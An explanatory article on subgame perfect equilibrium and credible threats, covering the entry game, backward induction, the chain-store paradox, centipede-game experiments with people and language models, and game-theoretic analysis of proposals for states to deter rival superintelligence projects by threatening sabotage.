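# Subgame perfect equilibrium and credible threats in AI strategy

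## What subgame perfect equilibrium requires and how it rules out empty threats

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, that every player would still want to carry out at any point the game could reach. The German economist Reinhard Selten defined it in 1965 as a stricter version of the older Nash equilibrium. Economists and political scientists use it mostly to distinguish threats and promises a player would keep from those the player would drop when the time came. Two proposals in AI policy depend on this distinction. In one, states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and in the other, rival developers promise to slow down.

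### One market and one threat

An established firm, the incumbent, has a local market to itself. Another firm, the entrant, can enter or stay out. If it enters, the incumbent either cooperates, by keeping prices up and sharing the customers, or fights a price war. If the entrant stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 5. If it enters, each firm gets 2 from cooperation or 0 from a price war. The online textbook chapter *Subgame Perfection* uses these payoffs for a coffee van deciding whether to park near a university where a café already serves the students. The numbers are illustrative, and Trockel (1986) points out in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* that only their order matters for the basic result. Both firms like a price war least, but the entrant likes a shared market best and the incumbent likes having no rival best.

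Suppose the incumbent announces that it will fight any entry. The table lists what each pair of plans pays, with the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent plans to cooperate if entered | Incumbent plans to fight if entered |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant comes in | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Entrant stays out | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In one equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent cooperates. The entrant would drop from 2 to 1 by staying out, and the incumbent would drop from 2 to 0 by fighting. In another, the incumbent plans to fight any entry and the entrant stays out. The threat deters the entrant, who would drop from 1 to 0 by entering. As long as the entrant stays out, the incumbent never has to fight and earns 5 whatever it plans, so it gains nothing by changing its plan.

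Suppose the entrant comes in anyway. The incumbent then gets 0 if it fights and 2 if it doesn't, so it doesn't fight. An entrant that can work this out expects 2 from coming in and 1 from staying out, so it comes in whatever the incumbent announced beforehand. The Nash condition doesn't rule out the threat because it requires only that no player would gain by switching plans, given the others' plans. As long as the entrant stays out, the incumbent never has to fight, so planning to fight doesn't lower its payoff.

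### The definitions

Game theorists draw a situation like this as a game tree, a diagram that shows who moves when, what they know and the payoffs at each ending. A strategy is a complete plan that names a choice for every point in the tree at which the player might have to move, including points the player expects never to reach. Those points matter because the entrant's decision to stay out depends entirely on what the incumbent would do after an entry that never happens. We can examine that response only if the incumbent's strategy includes it.

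A subgame is a part of the tree that people could play on its own. It starts at a single move, made by a player who knows exactly where in the tree the game is, and includes everything that can follow. If a later player cannot tell two points apart, the subgame must contain both or neither. The whole tree also counts as a subgame. The entry game therefore has two subgames, the whole game and the incumbent's reply once the entrant has come in.

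A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. "Stay out, fight" is not subgame perfect, because the incumbent would do better by cooperating if the entrant came in. "Come in, cooperate" is a Nash equilibrium in both subgames, so it is subgame perfect. A threat is credible if the player who makes it would prefer to carry it out when the time came.

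For a finite tree in which every player sees all earlier moves, there is a mechanical way to find such an equilibrium, which game theorists call backward induction:

1. Go to the decisions after which only endings follow.
2. At each of them, pick the option that pays the mover most, whatever it pays anyone else.
3. Erase the decision and write in its place the payoffs that the chosen option leads to.
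4. Repeat with the decisions that now come last, until the opening move has its answer.
5. Collect all the choices, including those on branches that play will never reach. Together they make up a complete strategy for each player.

Backward induction solves the entry game in two steps. The incumbent moves last and gets 2 from cooperating and 0 from fighting, so it cooperates, and we replace its decision with the resulting payoffs of 2 for each player. The entrant then compares 2 for entering with 1 for staying out, so it enters.

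*Subgame Perfection* proves that the procedure always finds an equilibrium. Like the procedure, the proof builds from smaller trees to larger ones. A tree without decisions needs no solving. In any larger tree, each option at the opening move leads to a smaller tree, which the proof assumes the procedure has already solved. The first mover picks the option whose solved outcome gives them the highest payoff, so they cannot gain by changing the opening move. Nobody can gain by changing a later move, because the smaller trees are already in equilibrium. If two options tie, either choice gives a valid equilibrium, so a game with ties may have several equilibria. A game has exactly one if there are no ties.

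The definition reaches further than the procedure. In another example from the same chapter, player 1 opens by choosing A or B. B ends the game and pays 1 to player 1 and 7 to player 2. After A the two move at the same time, player 1 choosing C or D and player 2 choosing X or Y, with these payoffs (player 1's first):

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| C | −1, 2 | 0, −1 |
| D | 2, 3 | −1, 1 |

Player 2 wants player 1 to choose B, and might threaten to play Y after A. If player 1 believes the threat, A brings at most 0 and B brings 1, so the threat supports a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 chooses B. But after A, X pays player 2 more than Y whether player 1 plays C or D. Player 2 would therefore play X, player 1's best response is D, and A gives player 1 a payoff of 2. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is A, followed by D and X. Because the players move simultaneously after A, neither has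 the last move, so the analyst solves that part as a separate game and then works back from its equilibrium.

### Schelling's question and Selten's oligopoly

The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote about such threats some years before Selten's definition, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book on bargaining and nuclear deterrence written during the first nuclear arms race. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, restates its central difficulty. A threat or promise is often useful to its maker only because it influences what the other side does. Once the other side has acted, there is no general reason to expect that the maker will still want to keep it if doing so would leave them worse off.

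Game theory at the time was badly equipped for this. John von Neumann, one of its founders, had argued that any game tree can be reduced to a table of complete plans, but Myerson notes that this reduction tends to suppress questions of timing and information. In the table for the entry game, "stay out, fight" looks as sound as "come in, cooperate", and only the order of moves shows that the threat to fight is empty.

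Selten's theses in mathematics had dealt with games in tree form, which very few people worked on then. In *Biographical*, the memoir he wrote for his 1994 Nobel prize, he recalls running experiments in the early 1960s on an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, in which demand adjusts slowly to prices. The full model proved too difficult to analyse, so he solved a simplified version and found an equilibrium that seemed natural. But the game had many other equilibria, and he defined subgame perfection to say what was special about the one he had found. The article came out in German in 1965 as a study of an oligopoly model with "demand inertia". Selten did not suspect at the time that people would cite it almost exclusively for the definition.

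Later accounts suggest that Selten got the idea from Schelling. The Nobel Prize's *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to the prize that Schelling shared, credits Schelling's analysis of credible commitments with inspiring Selten's refinement. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the same award describes Selten as formalizing Schelling's ideas about credible threats. Myerson traces the connection to a 1964 paper, in which Selten remarked that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to promises and threats, and that cooperative game theory had assumed those questions away. Myerson reports a similar remark in the 1965 article. So Selten knew Schelling's work and acknowledged it at the time, but the stronger claim that Schelling prompted the definition itself comes from later writers. In his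 memoir, Selten does not mention Schelling and says he introduced the definition because the oligopoly model had too many equilibria.

### How commitment changes the tree

Schelling was also interested in how people make threats credible. His central observation was that a player can gain by making some of their own options worse. A commitment is a step a player takes in advance to remove some of their later options, or change the payoffs of those options, so that they will keep a threat or promise.

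The incumbent can make its threat to fight credible by changing its own payoffs, as an invented addition to the entry game shows. Before the entrant decides, the incumbent publicly deposits a bond of 3 with an outsider, which it forfeits if it ever cooperates with an entrant. Cooperating after an entry now pays the incumbent 2 − 3 = −1, while fighting still pays 0, so it would fight. The entrant, working backwards, sees that it would get 0 by entering and 1 by staying out, so it stays out. The incumbent then keeps its bond and gets 5. Without the bond it would get only 2, so posting the bond is itself part of the subgame perfect equilibrium of the longer game.

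The bond must exceed 2, since with a bond of 1 the incumbent would still get 1 from cooperating and 0 from fighting. The entrant must learn of the bond before choosing whether to enter. The incumbent must also be unable to get the money back. If the outsider would return the deposit on request, the game tree has one more move, in which the incumbent asks for the money after entry, and the threat is as empty as before. The Nobel Prize's background paper makes the general point that commitments that are easy to reverse will not win large concessions.

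It also warns about both sides making incompatible commitments. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the entrant has signed a lease that costs it 2 if it stays out. Its payoff from staying out is now −1, so it enters even if a price war is certain. An incumbent that knows of the lease will not post a bond, because it would get 0 with the bond and 2 by cooperating. If each firm commits without knowing what the other has done, they fight a price war and both get 0.

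Schelling's other devices work on the same principle. A general burns the bridges behind his own troops so the enemy knows they cannot retreat. A firm's owners negotiate through a manager who has no authority to make concessions, even if the owners later want to make them. A politician makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Later economists added ordinary investments to the list. A firm that builds an expensive plant with low running costs gives itself a reason to produce a lot, so competitors may hold back.

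A threat can deter without being certain, which led Schelling to "threats that leave some things to chance". In the entry game, suppose the incumbent could bind itself to fight with some probability *p*. Entering then gives the entrant an average payoff of 2(1 − *p*), so it stays out if *p* is above one half. This threshold depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their order. The weaker threat is better than a certain one if the incumbent may have misjudged its rival. Suppose the entrant will enter regardless with probability *q*. A certain threat to fight is then worth 5(1 − *q*) to the incumbent, whereas a threat at just over one half is worth about 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, because when deterrence fails the firms still share the market about half the time. Making no threat is worth 2, so the weaker threat is better than none if *q* is below about three quarters.

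Brinkmanship applies this idea over time. One side raises the risk of open conflict in small steps, none of which does it much harm, and the other side can stop the process by giving way. The threatener must not control whether conflict breaks out, though. If the incumbent tosses a coin in private to decide whether to fight and is free to ignore the result, the threat deters nobody.

### Where the definition stops helping

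Some games have no subgames apart from the whole game. When all players move at once, no one moves later knowing what the others did, so subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria. The background paper describes two countries that decide simultaneously whether to mobilize over a patch of territory, with war the worst outcome for both. Subgame perfection allows the equilibrium in which only one country mobilizes, the equilibrium in which only its neighbour does, and the equilibrium in which both randomize and so run some risk of war.

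Hidden moves have the same effect, and they can make the result depend on how the analyst draws the tree. Trockel redrew the entry game so that the incumbent fixes its reply first and the entrant decides without seeing it. Trockel argued that this tree describes the same decision as the original, because the reply takes effect only if the entrant enters. But the entrant no longer knows which of two points it has reached, so the only subgame is the whole game, and "stay out, fight" is therefore subgame perfect. The two trees may not be equivalent, though, because most firms can reconsider after an entry, which puts them back in the original game.

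Selten's 1975 repair, the "trembling hand", requires an equilibrium to withstand a tiny chance that any player makes any move by mistake. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of accidental entry makes cooperation the incumbent's better plan, which rules out "stay out, fight" in Trockel's tree too. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, instead requires each player to hold consistent beliefs about moves they haven't seen and to choose the best action given those beliefs. It allows "stay out, fight" because the entrant may believe that the incumbent has already chosen to fight.

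Backward induction can't be used in games without a last move, because it starts from the last move. The definition of subgame perfect equilibrium still applies, but it tends to allow too many equilibria. Myerson's version of the prisoners' dilemma, the standard model of conflict between individual and joint interest, shows why. Two players choose at the same time to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 30, and if both are aggressive, each gets 20. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by being aggressive whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be aggressive and get 20 each.

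Suppose the players repeat the game forever and both follow the plan "be friendly until someone is aggressive, then be aggressive always". A player who is aggressive first gains 20 once and loses 10 in every later round. If players value a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, those losses are worth 10δ/(1 − δ) today, which is more than 20 whenever δ is above two thirds. Sufficiently patient players therefore stay friendly. The punishment is credible because a player who expects the other to be aggressive does best by being aggressive in return. But aggression in every round from the start is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, and so are many patterns in between.

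The general result is called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If the players care enough about the future, almost any division of average payoffs can be the outcome of an equilibrium, as long as their moves can produce it and it gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. Robert Aumann proved a general version for Nash equilibria in 1959. Extending it to subgame perfect equilibria took until the 1970s and 1980s, and it was not obvious that this would succeed, because punishing others can also hurt the punisher. Players must have a reason to carry out a punishment, a reason to punish anyone who fails to, and so on without end. The theorem shows that future punishment can sustain cooperation but not whether it will, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a prediction.

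Such arrangements can sometimes survive a fixed end. In Myerson's example, two players play the prisoners' dilemma once and then play a different game once. In the second game, each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 40 and the other gets 0. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria of this second game, so "I will be friendly tomorrow only if we are both friendly today" is credible. A player who is aggressive today gains 20 but loses 30 tomorrow. If the last round has only one possible equilibrium, earlier play cannot change it, and backward induction then applies to the rounds before it. Selten found the results of this reasoning hard to accept when he extended the entry game to twenty markets.

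## The chain-store paradox, the centipede game, and how people and AI models play

In Selten's longer game, published in 1978, a chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one firm that might open a rival shop. The 20 firms decide in a fixed order, and each knows everything that happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs in each town are the same as in the entry game. The store gets 5 if the firm stays out, 2 if the firm enters and the store cooperates, and 0 if the store fights a price war. The store wants the largest total payoff over all 20 towns.

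Backward induction starts in town 20. No later entrant is left to deter, so the store cooperates, and entrant 20 comes in regardless of what happened in earlier towns. Fighting in town 19 therefore can't change what happens in town 20, so the store cooperates there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Every entrant comes in, and the store earns 20 × 2 = 40.

Selten compared this with a deterrence plan, in which the store fights any entry in the first 17 towns and cooperates in the last three. Suppose the store fights two early entrants, the other 15 stay out, and the last three come in. The store earns 0 + 75 + 6 = 81, about twice as much. Selten accepted the logic of the induction but found the deterrence plan more convincing. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) summarizes his reason: entrants who had watched several price wars would adjust their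 behaviour. Trockel imagines entrant 8 after seven price wars in a row. The induction still implies that the store will cooperate, but entrant 8 would take a real risk by relying on it. If the fights keep entrants 8 to 16 out, the store earns 45 from those nine towns.

Selten called this conflict the chain-store paradox. He attributed it to the limits of human rationality, arguing that people make decisions at several levels and can understand the rational solution without acting on it.

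As in a single town, the threat to fight supports a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame perfect one. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives the pair "always fight, never enter" as an example.

### Small doubts about the last move

*Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981), an early reply to Selten, dropped the assumption that players can be certain of each other's later moves. In Rosenthal's example, a person chooses between a sure sum and a gamble on a stranger. If the person gambles, the stranger decides whether the person gets a million dollars and the stranger gets one dollar, or both get nothing. A sensible stranger would take the dollar, but most people would still accept a sure sum below a million. Rosenthal concluded that players should assign probabilities to other people's later moves,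 as they would to the weather, and then work backwards.

In his main example, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass, for up to ten moves. Compared with stopping, passing lowers a player's payoff by 1 if the other then stops, but raises it by 2 if the other also passes and the player stops on their next turn. At the last move, the player gets 11 by stopping and 10 by passing. Under backward induction, the first player stops at once and both get 0, although each would get 10 if both passed to the end. Ken Binmore later described a version with 100 moves and named it the centipede game.

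Rosenthal supposed that players usually choose the better option, and that they make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it. In his illustration, the chance of choosing the better option is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the gain from choosing it, up to a maximum of 1. The last mover gains 1 by stopping, and so passes by mistake with probability 0.1. The player who moves just before that gets 8 from stopping and an expected 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 from passing. Stopping is still better, but only by 0.7, so the probability of passing rises to 0.22. The table continues the calculation with the same rule, assuming that players don't expect to make mistakes themselves.

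| Move, counted from the end | Mover's payoff from stopping | Mover's average payoff from passing | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 11 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 8 | 7.30 | 0.22 |
| 3rd | 9 | 8.66 | 0.36 |
| 4th | 6 | 6.09 | 0.54 |
| 5th | 7 | 7.61 | 0.74 |
| 6th | 4 | 5.30 | 1.00 |

Working backward, passing becomes the better choice by the fourth move from the end and certain by the sixth. A one-in-ten doubt about the last mover therefore reverses the prediction for the start of the game.

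The same thing can happen to the chain store. If entrant 20 thinks the store might fight, entering is worth less to it. The store then has more reason to fight in town 19, which makes entrant 19 more cautious. Rosenthal argued that the store would deter most entrants under many rules of this kind. The result depends on the probabilities, though, and he admitted that he had no general method for finding them. If players made no mistakes, the induction would still hold.

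### Reputation and its weak points

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, instead modeled entrants as unsure what kind of store they face. Kreps and Wilson allowed a small chance of a "strong" store that earns more by fighting than by cooperating even in a single town. Milgrom and Roberts allowed a small chance of an "aggressive" store that can only fight. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early entrants, because if it cooperates once, everyone learns that it is ordinary and all later entrants come in.

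A store's reputation is the probability entrants assign to it being tough. As in the entry game, an entrant stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. An ordinary store always cooperates in town 20, so it needs a reputation above one half to deter the last entrant. In town 19 an ordinary store would sometimes fight to protect its reputation, so one quarter is enough. The reputation needed halves with each town further from the end. Suppose entrants start out thinking there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is tough. The first 11 then stay out. In the other nine towns, an ordinary store does no better on average than cooperating, so it expects 11 × 5 + 9 × 2 = 73 in total, compared with 40 if entrants were sure it was ordinary.

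This calculation assumes that entrants learn about the store only from its fights. Dilmé and Kolb add a public signal after each town, such as news about the store's finances, that gives some evidence of its type. The news tends to weaken an ordinary store's undeserved reputation, so building one is worth less. If the signal is weak, the store still fully deters entry in the early towns of a long enough series. If the signal is informative enough relative to the cost of a price war, the store never fully deters entry, however long the series and however patient the store.

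It is also unclear why a store would be tough. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that it might have committed itself in advance, for instance through contracts that reward its managers for fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) tested that suggestion in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, using a model in which the store has a small chance of being able to bind itself to a plan for all the towns, and entrants see the plan with a small chance of error. Every entrant then comes in and the store never fights, so the paradox returns in full.

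If the committed store planned to fight anywhere, there would be a last town where it would fight. An uncommitted store would gain nothing by fighting there, because everyone enters afterwards anyway. Until then it has copied the committed store, so the entrant has learned nothing and still thinks a commitment unlikely. The entrant therefore comes in, and the committed store would have done better to plan to cooperate. Announcing the plan doesn't help, because entrants already firmly believe that a committed store would choose a particular plan, and they treat an announcement of any other plan as a mistake.

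This argument doesn't apply to a store that likes fighting, and Adolph and Wolfstetter rule out commitments to fight at random. In a related one-round model, allowing random commitments restores an equilibrium in which commitment works. Still, the bond in the entry game deterred entry because the entrant saw it clearly, and even a small chance of misreading a commitment can matter a lot.

### What a surprising move means

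Philip Reny and Binmore raised a more basic objection. Under backward induction, the first player in the centipede game stops at once. If the first player passes instead, the second is supposed to stop, because the first would stop at the next turn. But the second player has just seen the first make a move that the theory rules out for a rational player. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) summarize Reny's point that the players' shared belief in each other's rationality cannot survive the first pass. The second player may then reasonably pass as well, hoping that the first will pass again. If so, passing at the start may have been rational. Rosenthal had already asked whether a player should ignore such evidence.

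Robert Aumann defended backward induction in 1995. He assumed common knowledge of rationality: all the players are rational, all know that they are, all know that the others know it, and so on. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) summarizes his result as showing that common knowledge of rationality leads to the subgame perfect outcome, while rationality alone does not. Under Aumann's assumption the first player stops at once, so nobody has to interpret a surprising pass.

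Aumann and his critics disagree about moves that are never made. To see that stopping is best, the first player has to predict what the second would do after a pass. Aumann's assumption settles this because it requires players to choose well at every point in the tree, including points they know they will not reach. His critics reply that a pass would be evidence against the assumption. The theorem holds either way, but a player who has just seen someone pass cannot use it to decide what to do.

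How much this matters depends on the game. In the one-market entry game, the incumbent moves last and only has to compare payoffs of 2 and 0, so its beliefs about the entrant's reasoning don't matter. In a long game, each prediction depends on beliefs about many later choices, and the same players keep giving evidence about themselves through their moves.

### How people play

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had people play for a pot of money that grew with every pass. The first mover stopped at once in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of games with higher stakes, according to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, a teaching page. Only 23 of 662 games reached the final outcome, and most ended in the middle or later. McKelvey and Palfrey explained this with a version of the reputation model. If players think there is a small chance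 that the other is an altruist who always passes, selfish players gain by passing early and become more likely to stop as the pot grows.

Another possible explanation is that people can't work backwards through six moves. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested this in 2009 with chess players, who reason this way all the time. When chess players faced each other, 69% of the games ended at the first move, and all 26 Grandmasters who moved first stopped. Chess players stopped less often against students, which suggests that their view of the opponent mattered.

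Levitt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 206 players at two American chess tournaments and got nearly the opposite result. Stopping at once paid the first mover $4 and the other player $1, while passing to the end paid them $256 and $64. Only 3.9% of the games ended at the first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped there.

The same pairs also played a race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. Working backwards from 100 shows that a player who reaches 90 can guarantee a win, and so can one who reaches 80, 70 and so on down to 10. The second mover can always reach 10 and therefore win. Trust and generosity don't matter here, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In 57.3% of pairs, one player reached 10 and then every later winning total. When players could add any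 number from 1 to 10, which makes the winning totals less obvious (1, 12, 23 and so on), only 12.6% of pairs solved the game at the first step.

The fifteen players who made no mistakes in either race had ten chances between them to stop at the first move of the centipede game, and never did. So passing in the centipede game is poor evidence that someone can't reason backwards. First movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, so a selfish player with accurate expectations about the others would have passed too. Expectations can't explain the last move, though, where 37% of the players who got that far passed and gave up a certain $64. Some of them must have wanted to reward the other player, or made a mistake. One Grandmaster said "this man is my friend. I can trust him" about his unseen opponent.

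The two chess studies used nearly the same game and the same kind of player, and nobody has fully explained why their results differ. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often agree to draws or share prize money, so their subjects may have seen the game as a chance to cooperate.

Researchers also disagree about how much generosity matters. Iriberri and colleagues gave people 16 different centipede games, including some in which the pot stayed the same or shrank, to separate the competing explanations. Most of the passing fitted one of two patterns. Some people seemed to assume that others think fewer steps ahead than they do, while others seemed to make errors of the kind Rosenthal described, which are rarer when they lose more money. Altruism explained very little. But Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*,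 found that people who passed tended to be more generous in a separate task of dividing money. Scores on a test of careful reasoning did not predict how people played. Generous people may also expect more generosity from others, so this link doesn't show whether they passed because of their own generosity or because of that expectation.

That experiment had two versions. If both players passed to the end, they got nothing in one version and an equal split in the other. In both versions, the subgame perfect equilibrium is for the first player to stop immediately, but the equal split made people about 24 percentage points more likely to pass all the way.

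### How language models play

Researchers could compare AI systems with these human results. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (October 2026), Saponara, Abels and colleagues tested eight language models on the same two six-move games. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and measured how likely each model was to answer "stop" at each move.

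GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B stopped almost every time at most moves, which matches backward induction. The researchers also gave the models the comprehension test from the human experiment. GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.4-Mini scored below 23%, while most of the others scored above 97%. A model that doesn't understand the rules can't have worked out the equilibrium, so stopping alone is weak evidence that a model used backward induction.

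GPT-5.1 passed at every move when the game ended in an equal split. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, stopped every time from the third move on. Most models played much the same way whichever ending the game had, although the ending greatly affected how people played. Instructions affected the models more than the ending did. When the researchers told models to act on the preferences of particular human participants, the more generous profiles generally led to more passing.

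*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) looked at last rounds instead. In the study, 25 models played ten-round cooperation games, mostly versions of the prisoners' dilemma and of paying into a common fund, and the prompt included the number of rounds. Cooperating in the last round of a prisoners' dilemma can only lose a player points, as it would in a one-round game. People still cooperate in about 10–20% of last rounds.

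| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro played much like the players in the reputation models, cooperating while it could still benefit from doing so and not afterwards. But the larger models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed computer strategies, with one trial per pairing. One of these strategies was tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The best reply to it in Affonso's standard prisoners' dilemma is to cooperate for nine rounds and then stop, so Gemini could have played as it did without any theory of what a rational opponent would do.

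Claude Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation is harder to explain by self-interest. Affonso suggests that the model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but he can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction to these choices. The 56.9% figure also combines results from ten games, and in a few of them, such as one about whether to go to a crowded bar, the selfish choice isn't always best.

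Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these experiments, and earlier results are a poor guide to how the new ones will play. In Affonso's data, overall cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models.

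## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

States would face a version of the incumbent's problem if one of them came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. A rival could threaten to sabotage the project, but an attack might start a war, and the threat is not credible if the rival would rather back down when the time comes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) nevertheless proposed a deterrence regime built on such threats. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

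According to the proposal, this kind of deterrence is already the default, because AI projects are easy to damage and great powers won't let a rival get far ahead. It also recommends that states make this deterrence more stable, for instance by telling each other what would provoke an attack and by allowing inspections. Someone could reject the first claim and still think that states should change the payoffs until the threats work.

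In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the claim about today's world into three premises and gives a rough probability for each. Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China is threatening sabotage.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
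3. If China does that, the US backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises gives about 25%. The premises are in chronological order, but the two governments would reason backwards from the last one. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the US to escalate, and that the US may decide not to race if it expects to back down later. In the second case, China would not attack, so a premise that requires an attack leaves out the most successful kind of deterrence.

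### A game with one threat

The argument fits a small game tree. State B either races for superintelligence or holds back, in which case both states get 0. If B races, state A either sabotages the project or gives way. Let *L* be A's loss if B succeeds, *q* the chance that sabotage works, and *C* the expected harm and expense to A of an attack, including any retaliation.

If A gives way, it loses *L*. If it attacks, it loses *C* and still loses *L* with probability 1 − *q*. Attacking is therefore better when *qL* is greater than *C*. All the payoffs in this section are invented for illustration. With *L* = 100 and *C* = 30, sabotage at *q* = 0.6 averts an expected loss of 60, which is greater than *C*, so the threat is credible. At *q* = 0.2 it averts only 20, so A would give way whatever it had announced.

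B's decision depends on its own payoffs. Suppose success adds 100 to B's payoff and an attack subtracts 20, whether or not the attack works.

| Chance that sabotage works | A's reply if B races | B's expected payoff from racing | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Gives way | 100 | Races |
| 0.6 | Sabotages | 40 − 20 = 20 | Races |
| 0.9 | Sabotages | 10 − 20 = −10 | Holds back |

When *q* is between 0.3 and 0.8, the threat is credible but does not deter B. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, B races and A attacks. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar outcome in tabletop exercises, where the US and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly. Its author had yet to see an exercise in which cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

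The value of winning affects both whether A would carry out its threat and whether the threat would deter B. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, since rivals might steal the models or stay close behind, and could keep nuclear forces that survive an attack. If A stood to lose only 40 from B's success, sabotage at *q* = 0.6 would avert an expected loss of 24 but cause one of 30, so the threat would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state whose AI systems did all its AI research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. But such a lead would also make winning more valuable. MIRI argues that merely delaying a state won't deter it from trying for global dominance. In the example, B would race even at *q* = 0.9 if success were worth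 more than 200 to it.

Another objection concerns the 20 that B loses from an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, who argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as it would from sabotage. If the two losses are exactly equal, B loses nothing extra from an attack and should race at any *q* below 1. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would race regardless of the consequences, but they argue that threats would help even if it did. B would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose safer methods if A aimed its threats at the most dangerous ones.

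A could also threaten to damage more than the project. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which would leave B worse off even if the project succeeded. At *q* = 0.6, A would have to raise the damage to B from 20 to more than 40, perhaps by attacking targets unrelated to AI. That would also raise A's expected cost, and if *C* went above 60, A would no longer want to attack.

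### Whether A can tell that B is racing

So far A has known that B is racing. If A can't distinguish a race from ordinary AI development, its decision doesn't begin a subgame, and A has to rely on *p*, the probability it assigns to B racing. If B isn't racing, A loses *C* by attacking and averts nothing, so A attacks only if *pqL* is greater than *C*. With *q* = 0.6 and the other numbers as before, A attacks only if it thinks B is more likely than not to be racing.

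Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly warrants an attack. Suppose B's race consisted of 20 steps that each reduced A's payoff by 5. Attacking to stop one step would avert an expected loss of 3 but reduce A's payoff by 30. A would attack only if it also considered the later steps that this one would lead to.

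Hendrycks has suggested that fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors, should trigger sabotage. MIRI objects that this is about the last moment when anyone could react. Earlier triggers are hard to define, because a model trained to write software may also become better at AI research, and its developers can't reliably predict its abilities. MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular, because A is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

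Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. If talks don't make A's limits clear, small early attacks can.

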